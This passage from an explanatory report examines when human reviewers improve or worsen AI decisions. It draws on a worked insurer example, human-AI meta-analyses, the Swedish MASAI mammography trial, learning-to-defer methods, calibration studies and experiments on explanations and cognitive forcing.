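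A few very harmful errors can determine whether reviewers reduce total harm. Suppose that 20 of the AI's 2,000 errors each do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, perhaps by refusing urgent surgery, and that the reviewers introduce only ordinary errors. Counting an ordinary error as one unit of harm, the AI alone does 3,980 units. Reviewers who catch half of the errors of each kind reduce this only slightly, to 3,950. If they still catch half of the ordinary errors but 18 of the 20 severe ones, the total falls to 3,150. If they catch only two severe errors, it rises to 4,750. The insurer could not tell which of these results to expect from a detection rate measured mostly on ordinary errors.

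### Reviewers who are worse than the AI

Participants in the heart-sound study did worse than their AI while it was working well, but better once it began to fail. An example from *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, helps explain why. At a hospital, an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and the doctors, working alone, diagnose 80% correctly. How often could the doctors tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones?

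Suppose that an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, that each case has two possible answers, and that the two make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases they will disagree about 26 times, with the doctor right in 8 of these disagreements and the AI in 18. A doctor who always follows their own judgement therefore fixes 8 of the AI's errors and introduces 18, while a doctor who always defers to the AI changes nothing. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to recognise when they are likely to be right in a disagreement. If the accuracies were reversed, the doctor could improve on the AI by always following their own judgement.

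Experimental results fit this reasoning. The best-known synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

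The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The results varied a great deal between experiments, and two differences stood out:

- **The kind of task.** In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell 0.27 short of the better party. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, it came out 0.19 ahead, although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Deciding whether to pay a claim belongs with the first group.
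- **Who was better alone.** When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to a reviewer's job.

In one set of experiments in the collection, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference must lie in *d* and *f*. On the birds, people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected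 some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Organisations tend to adopt an AI because it does the job better than their staff, but that is also when staff are least likely to improve its decisions. This is a problem for the usual business case.

### Does newer evidence change the picture?

The experiments in that synthesis mostly used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to think the result might fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

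The loss has since reappeared with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the results, and they rerun this process as new studies appear. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier synthesis. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Without outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant.

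The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of its models are presumably well behind current ones. With newer models, the AI would be better than the people checking it on more tasks, as it was with the hotel reviews.

A larger weakness is that the shortfall is based on 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the gain over people alone. The rest did not measure the AI by itself, so they can't show whether adding a person improves on the AI's decisions, which an organisation needs to know before it pays for reviewers. This gap is smaller in medicine. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 67 diagnostic studies compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone.

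In medical studies that compare AI alone with clinicians using AI, the clinician's contribution looks small or uncertain. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, AI alone detected 89% of patients with fractures, unaided people 83% and people with AI 88%, with almost no difference in false alarms. The 88% figure is uncertain because only three studies tested people with AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies and concluded that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

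Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone, then others in conversation with one of two language models, both now old. People alone got 55.5% right, and the stronger model alone got 71%. People working with that model did better than the model alone. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, which they could not have done just by copying its answers.

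Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older set of experiments, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI's answer and explanation but could not ask it anything. On average, the people with advice still beat the AI, though for one of the three tasks this result did not hold after accounting for which questions were chosen. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who worked alone. A claims reviewer who receives a recommendation to sign is in much the same position as the people who received advice. Letting reviewers question the AI might therefore help, but answering a quiz question with an AI is a different task from checking a finished decision, so the gain may not carry over.

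### Breast screening in Sweden

In Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the analysis tested many such factors. But one large randomised trial of a new division of labour went well.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The two groups were almost equal in size. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the following results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

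| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The number of false positives (women recalled who turned out not to have cancer) was almost the same in both groups.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to turn on the AI's marks on suspicious spots only after reading the scan themselves.

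Hernström and colleagues say they showed radiologists the scores to create "a beneficial bias". Cancers are very rare in screening, which makes them easy to miss. Knowing that a scan is in the high-risk group gives a radiologist a reason to look harder, and knowing it is in the low-risk group is a reason not to recall a healthy woman over a faint shadow. The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it could not measure how much showing the scores contributed. Two earlier studies that added AI to screening in other ways found only 4–5% more cancers, but they also used different software.

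The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not more than 20% worse, and it did.

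Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of that increase comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of the additional cancers would never have harmed anyone, the benefit is smaller than the increase suggests. But many were probably worth finding, because most were small invasive cancers and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early growths.

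MASAI is good evidence that radiologists and an AI can do better than two radiologists. It had no group screened by AI alone, so it does not directly show that the radiologists improved on the AI, but its recall figures hint that they did. The software flagged 655 scans as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. If they had obeyed every flag, they would have recalled about 400 more women than the 1,110 they did recall. Some of those 400 may have had cancer, but Hernström and colleagues consider the radiologists' freedom to dismiss flags important for keeping false positives low.

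The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one make of scanner. Its radiologists had moderate to high experience, and less experienced radiologists might not do as well, according to an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a trial in November 2026 that is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

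### What accuracy leaves out

A reviewer who doesn't make decisions more accurate might still be worth having, for reasons an error count doesn't measure. A person who loses out from a decision may want to contest it before someone who can change it, hear an explanation, or know who is accountable if it was wrong.

Adding a reviewer does not automatically make decisions easier to explain or contest. In-Mind points out that a doctor who cannot tell why the AI chose a diagnosis cannot explain it to the patient, and that a doctor with no authority to change the decision does not make it easier to contest. Yet there is strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved. A reviewer with only nominal control can therefore make patients trust a system more without making it more trustworthy, and in that respect may be worse than no reviewer.

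People can contest a decision even if no one checked it in advance. Nick van Terheyden, the Cigna patient, appealed his denial and got his vitamin D test paid for, and the doctor who signed the denial contributed nothing to this. But appeals are a poor substitute for getting decisions right when few patients appeal.

His case also shows that an error rate depends on who defines an error. The refusal was presumably correct under Cigna's list of approved diagnoses, so a reviewer who paid the claim would have been marked as wrongly overriding it, even though the refusal was an error given his medical needs. An organisation that judges decisions by its own rules cannot use the resulting accuracy figures to detect a bad rule. A person who handles individual cases might notice one if they have information that the rule leaves out, but someone also has to listen to them.

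The remaining argument for review is that an AI may fail in ways its developers never tested. Its error rate is measured on a particular set of cases, and others may be harder. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average chance that an AI gives a mammogram with cancer a higher score than one without at about 89%, but in a new screening programme the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

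Review therefore protects the insurer in case the AI fails. In a normal year its reviewers add 960 errors, but if a fault raised the AI's error rate to 20% for a whole year, they would prevent 8,400. On these figures, review reduces errors overall if the AI is faulty for more than about a tenth of the year, or a little over five weeks. Few organisations would knowingly leave a system that bad running for so long, but they might not notice the fault.

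The argument assumes that reviewers catch errors just as well when the AI fails in an unfamiliar way, and the evidence on this is mixed. Few of the heart-sound participants noticed that their AI was failing. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks with examples unlike those the AI had learned from.

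Results were more encouraging at a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These workers had heard or read the caller's account, which the software did not use, while the heart-sound participants had no comparable source of information.

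## Which decisions should a person review, and at what point?

The invented insurer's reviewers make its decisions worse overall when they check every claim, but they would improve decisions on any group of claims where the AI is wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. If the insurer could identify those claims and send only them to review, it would get better decisions for less money.

### Severity, reversibility and reliability

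Whether a person should review a decision depends first on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. An insurer that wrongly pays for a $90 blood test loses only $90. If it wrongly refuses urgent surgery, the patient may win an appeal too late to have the operation. Undoing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it and complaining. Cigna could have reversed any wrong PxDx denial, but most would probably have stood because so few patients were likely to appeal.

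When a mistake would do serious harm that can't be undone, a person has to review the decision before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, calls this the "critical window" in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). For an AI agent, the review can mean approving its plan before it starts.

The AI's reliability matters too, but an overall error rate can hide large differences between types of case. An AI that is wrong on 2% of all claims might be wrong on 0.5% of prescriptions and 15% of rare procedures. It may also be reliable enough to take one action but not another. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, sets separate error limits for approving and blocking payments. In most of Deng's examples, at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent, and at most 5% of automatically blocked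 ones may be legitimate. The software may take an action by itself only where audited cases support the claim that its errors stay within the limit, and analysts decide the rest. Across three sets of past transactions, the evidence justified some automatic approval in every set but automatic blocking in only one.

The insurer could likewise let its AI pay claims but require a person to review every refusal. Cigna sensibly sorted its claims this way, but according to ProPublica, the human review was only nominal.

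### Every case, some cases, a sample, or afterwards

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every case | Can catch errors that nobody predicted | Expensive, and reviewers may add more errors than they fix |
| Defer selected cases | Puts reviewers' time where errors are common | Misses whatever the selection rule misses |
| Review a random sample | Gives a fair estimate of the error rate | Corrects few errors itself |
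| Audit afterwards | Delays nobody, and the outcome may be known by then | Too late for harm that nobody can undo |

Reviewing everything makes most sense when cases are few and mistakes are grave, or when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, as the child-welfare staff did after hearing the caller. Audits can reveal problems that no single case would. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of many outputs over days or weeks. Unfair treatment of a group, for example, may be visible only through systemic oversight.

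An organisation can combine these arrangements, as the US food-benefit programme SNAP does. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that each state draws a random sample of households on benefits every month. Auditors reopen the files, interview the households again and work out what each should have received. The federal government uses the results to estimate the state's payment error rate. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. Many states also use statistical models to choose cases for an extra check before the money goes out. The random audits help make good selection possible, because the models can learn from the audit records which kinds of case tend to contain errors.

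### How deferral works

Under a deferral rule, the system passes some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. The simplest version is a confidence threshold. The AI gives each output a confidence score, and a person reviews any that score below, say, 90%.

Setting the threshold so that people review fewer cases saves work but can let more errors through. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled ways of using AI to decide which scans need a second human reader. One cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine double reading had found. Another cut it by 37% and missed none.

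A 90% confidence threshold is reliable only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. Language models are often miscalibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

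An alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) tested this with small Qwen models. Agreement was a useful signal of correctness on school mathematics, but on medical exam questions even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one.

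For some purposes, the AI's confidence only needs to rank cases correctly. An insurer that can review 10,000 claims needs the 10,000 most doubtful ones, and it doesn't matter whether the AI's confidence in them is 60% or 95%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it did settle. Even the ranking can be worthless, though. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested the narrow task of identifying an author's age, the stated confidence of five out of six leading models was no useful guide to whether they were right.

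### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold ignores how good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of an AI that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should decide despite its low confidence. They propose "learning to defer", in which the system is trained to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who receives the deferred cases.

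*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) analyses mathematically when an AI should defer to a person. The ideal rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI. One could train the AI by itself, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. But an AI trained alone may waste its limited capacity on cases that the person would handle anyway. Suppose that the person is perfect on a large group of cases, and that the AI is too simple to do well on both that group and a smaller one. The AI should leave the large group to the person and specialise in the small one, but it will only learn to do so if its training takes the person's accuracy into account.

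Their solution treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each case, the model divides a total of 1 among all the answers, including "defer", and picks the largest share. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over past cases:

loss = −log(share for the right answer) − *e* × log(share for "defer")

Here *e* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. Each case trains the model toward the right answer, and the cases the person got right also train it toward deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training produces the ideal rule.

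Suitable real data are harder to get. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis assumes a set of cases with both the true answer and the person's answer, and conditions that stay the same after training. The insurer's records would not be suitable because its reviewers saw the AI's recommendation first, so their answers do not show what they would have decided alone.

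A reviewer's accuracy can also change over a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The paper's own system tracks how far into a session each case arrives and how well the person has done recently, and gives the AI more cases when the person seems tired. It beat standard learning to defer in three kinds of task, but mostly with simulated people. When the researchers replayed three real people's answers to an image-labelling task, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A system that rarely defers to a tired person also gets little data on whether they have recovered.

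### The insurer reviews a tenth of its claims

Suppose the insurer's AI flags the 10% of claims for which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 60% of the errors. The reviewers see 10,000 claims, and the AI's recommendation is wrong on 1,200 of them. They correct half of these errors, or 600, but also overturn 2% of the 8,800 correct recommendations, which adds 176 errors. The total number of errors falls from 2,000 to 1,576, and the work takes 1,000 hours instead of 10,000.

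| What the reviewers see | Errors among these claims | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All 100,000 claims | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 2,960 |
| 10,000 flagged claims with 60% of the errors | 1,200 | 600 | 176 | 1,576 |
| 10,000 flagged claims with 20% of the errors | 400 | 200 | 192 | 1,992 |
| 10,000 claims chosen at random | 200 | 100 | 196 | 2,096 |

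The gain depends almost entirely on how well the AI flags errors. If the flagged claims contain only 20% of the errors, the AI still does twice as well as chance, but 1,000 hours of review remove only eight errors, at a cost of $5,000 each. If the flagged claims contain 60% of the errors, each error removed costs about $94.

The calculation assumes that reviewers perform as well on flagged claims as on ordinary ones. They might do better, because they would see an error about every 50 minutes rather than every five hours, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But flagged claims are probably also harder to judge. If reviewers wrongly overturned 7% of the correct recommendations instead of 2%, they would introduce 616 errors while fixing 600.

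### How staffing sets the threshold

In practice, an organisation often knows how many reviewers it has before it chooses a confidence threshold for review. If the insurer has 1,000 hours of review a year, it sets the threshold so that 10,000 claims fall below it. With 500 hours, it would have to lower the threshold until only the 5,000 most doubtful claims fell below it.

Paying for more review hours is worthwhile only while the next claims in the ranking contain enough errors. Suppose the 10,000 most doubtful claims contain 1,200 errors, the next 10,000 contain 400, and the third 10,000 contain 150. Because reviewers also make mistakes, reviewing the second batch would remove a net total of only eight errors, and reviewing the third would add 122. If the insurer has more than 2,000 hours, it should let reviewers spend longer on each claim instead of giving them more claims.

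Workload also varies. The 10,000 flagged claims come to about 190 a week, or 19 hours of work. If the number rises by half one week, with the same threshold and staff, reviewers must let a queue build up or spend four minutes on each claim instead of six. Saketos and colleagues instead adjust the threshold to the queue. Their rule compares the expected cost of an AI error with the cost of a review, including the delay it causes to other cases. In their main example, a review costs a quarter as much as an error, so when there is no queue, any answer less than 75% likely to be right is worth reviewing. As the queue grows, the rule sends reviewers only the more doubtful answers. The rule assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so real reviewers should get fewer cases than it would send them.

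An average can hide peaks in the review workload. In Deng's tests on online payments, people had to review 24% of transactions on average, but more than 30% on about one day in eleven. For a set of card transactions, the average was 46%, but people had to review every transaction during at least one hour in twenty.

With a fixed quota of reviews, reviewers will receive the same number of claims even if the AI starts to fail and its confidence drops on thousands more, and the rest will go out unchecked. The insurer should therefore also track how many claims fall below its usual confidence threshold.

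Reviewers can correct more errors in the same time if a flag identifies what to check. Chohlas-Wood simulated SNAP reviews in 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) with error rates of 6% or more. Ranking cases by risk brought the rate below 6% in 25 of them, AI flags on specific discrepancies did so in 19, and combining the two did so in 26. Where both ranking alone and the combination worked, ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much. Much of that advantage comes from assuming that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an unguided check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct payments. It is still unclear whether AI can produce flags this good, but the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when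 Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

Even with good flags, 800 of the insurer's errors are among the 90,000 claims that nobody reviews. In these cases, the AI was wrong but confident. EDPS calls it a flawed assumption about human oversight that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people, because a system may not recognise that a case is beyond it. Asking the AI again may not help, since Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, found signs that some confident errors persist under small changes.

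Deferral can also fail without anyone noticing, because the insurer usually learns whether the AI was right only when a reviewer checks the case. Saketos and colleagues show that after a few lucky results, a system can overestimate its accuracy at one confidence level, stop deferring those cases, and never receive the evidence that would correct the estimate. They propose assuming the worst about each level until enough reviews have shown otherwise.

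Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases solves this more directly, because the sample does not depend on the AI's estimate of its own reliability. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that when one AI evaluates a medical AI, auditors review such a sample without seeing the evaluating AI's verdicts.

The insurer could sample 2% of its unflagged claims, which is 1,800 claims and 180 hours of ordinary review. About 16 of these claims would have been decided wrongly. The usual reviewers would find only eight of them and wrongly object to about 36 correct decisions, so they would report 44 errors. If a fault tripled the number of unflagged errors, they would report 59, and that increase would not signal the fault very clearly. The insurer would do better to spend the same 180 hours on 600 claims at 18 minutes each, if the extra time made the review much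 more accurate.

The lower the error rate an organisation wants to establish, the larger the sample it must audit. If the error rate is stable and auditors make no mistakes, 149 random cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Up to a point, auditing more can reduce the total number of cases people review, because better evidence lets the organisation automate more. In Deng's tests on online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of transactions in total when 5% were audited, 23.2% when 10% were audited, and 37.6% when 30% were audited.

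Random sampling is a poor way to find errors that are very rare and very serious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on a German programme in which AI tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists read them anyway and found 20 cancers. A random 2% sample would have contained, on average, 0.4 of those cancers. To find such errors, radiologists have to keep reading every scan or wait to see which women later develop cancer.

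Having radiologists read every scan tagged as normal may not be worthwhile. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher with AI support than without it, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. There would also have been 15% fewer women recalled with AI support than without it.

### Before or after seeing the AI's answer

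A reviewer can judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing the answer first is quicker and can direct the reviewer to the relevant evidence, as with the SNAP flags. Judging first protects the reviewer from anchoring, keeps their skills in use, and produces the independent answers needed for learning to defer. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, so the AI saves no time on that case.

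Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help in the heart-sound experiment, where participants abandoned correct answers once they saw that a failing AI had given a different one. The German screening programme had more success with a "safety net". Radiologists first read each scan without the AI's marks. If they judged it unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert pointed them to the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts in 260,739 examinations and rejected just over half. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in that group.

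This study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so it cannot prove that judging first was better than seeing the alert from the start. But the design avoided some of the heart-sound experiment's problems. The AI was working, it interrupted in fewer than 1% of examinations, and it gave the radiologist a specific spot to look at again. Colleagues also discussed the scan before recalling anyone, so accepting an alert did not settle the diagnosis.

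The insurer could copy this for its 10,000 flagged claims, though probably not for all 100,000. Reviewers would decide each claim from the file, and would see the AI's recommendation only if they were about to refuse a claim that it recommended paying.

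## What do reviewers need in order to judge and overrule the AI?

Sending the right claims to reviewers helps only if they can tell which recommendations are wrong and feel free to reject them. What their screen shows largely determines whether they can spot the errors. How free they feel to reject a recommendation depends on their working conditions, including how long they have for each claim, what their managers measure, and what happens to people who often disagree with the software.

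### Evidence that the AI did not write

A reviewer who sees only the AI's recommendation and its reasons can check whether the reasons make sense, but not whether they are true. An AI that has misread a doctor's letter will probably give sensible reasons based on the misreading. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the letter. Cigna's doctors apparently had no such source documents.

People use such evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's true-or-false verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The two documents behind each verdict were a click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both every time. Earlier studies that linked to outside pages had click rates of 10–28%. The AI's explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of participants without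 an explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with one.

Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts but only 36% of the wrong ones. Every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Rejecting a verdict was also easy because it only meant choosing to do more research.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking an AI's answers: the whole source document, passages picked out of it by a keyword search, and a language model's explanation. People checked answers faster with the passages or the explanations than with the whole document. But the explanations also led them to rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The passages worked well for simple checks, while the whole document may be better for complicated ones. A claims reviewer might therefore need only one clause to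 see whether a policy covers a test, but the full medical record to judge whether the patient needed it.

### Explanations

An explanation often gives people a reason to agree with the AI, when it is supposed to expose bad reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

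Some participants also saw two separate assessments from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for participants who did not see the two assessments. The drop came from cases where the assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. An insurer that shows reviewers a second AI's opinion may have the same problem.

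Accuracy still improved, from 61.8% for people with neither aid to 66.9% for people with both, because people with both agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have scored 75%. The new screen had mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI, which a manager who looked only at accuracy would mistake for better reviewing. In terms of the break-even condition, the screen lowered *f* without raising *d*.

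Explanations can help when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the whole task. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. A reviewer can check "excluded by clause 14" against the policy in seconds, but checking a paragraph about why a treatment was unnecessary may take longer than reading the file.

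The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led people with no experience of AI to switch to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, against 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled experienced people more often than text did, 59.0% of the time. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose.

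### Confidence displays

A confidence score should show reviewers where to look more closely. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that when the AI displayed low confidence, users trusted and agreed with it less, and took longer to make a diagnosis.

A certainty score is useful only if the AI is right more often when the score is higher. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study used 63% of the verdicts with a displayed certainty above 50%, and 47% of those below. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. The score influenced people even though it contained no information about which verdicts were right.

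Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in the AI but were not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. A reviewer who sees a low score still has to work out the right answer, and cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, the displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

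Errors the AI makes with high confidence are the most dangerous, because a high score encourages the reviewer to check less carefully. The insurer has another reason to leave the score off the screen, which is that it has already used confidence to pick its 10,000 most doubtful claims, so the score would add little.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a first impression. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it by asking people to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate on a plate of food. Some had to choose for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it.

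When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who simply received its suggestion with an explanation made the same mistake 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Participants who liked the design they were using also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor basis for choosing a design.

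Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer outputs. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People who first answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions. An adjusted analysis puts the assumptions group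 last for accuracy, but it also reverses which tasks were hardest, so it may contain a labelling error.

Asking reviewers to judge first, one of the simplest kinds of forcing, also failed to help in the heart-sound experiment. A forced pause gives reviewers time but no new information, so it is probably more useful when they can also see the evidence.

### Why a sensible reviewer accepts too much

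A reviewer with a good screen may still have little reason to use it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. Working out a case takes effort and accepting the AI's answer takes almost none, so a rational reviewer accepts whenever:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the reviewer is right − (effort / stakes)

The stakes are what the reviewer gains in pay, or avoids in penalties, by getting the decision right. Suppose they are worth ten times the effort of working out the answer independently. A reviewer who would be right 95% of the time by doing that work will instead accept any AI answer that is at least 85% likely to be right, even though doing the work would give a better decision when that likelihood is between 85% and 95%. If nobody discovers wrong decisions, the stakes shrink and the reviewer accepts even worse answers. A tight quota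 has the same effect because it makes the effort harder to spare.

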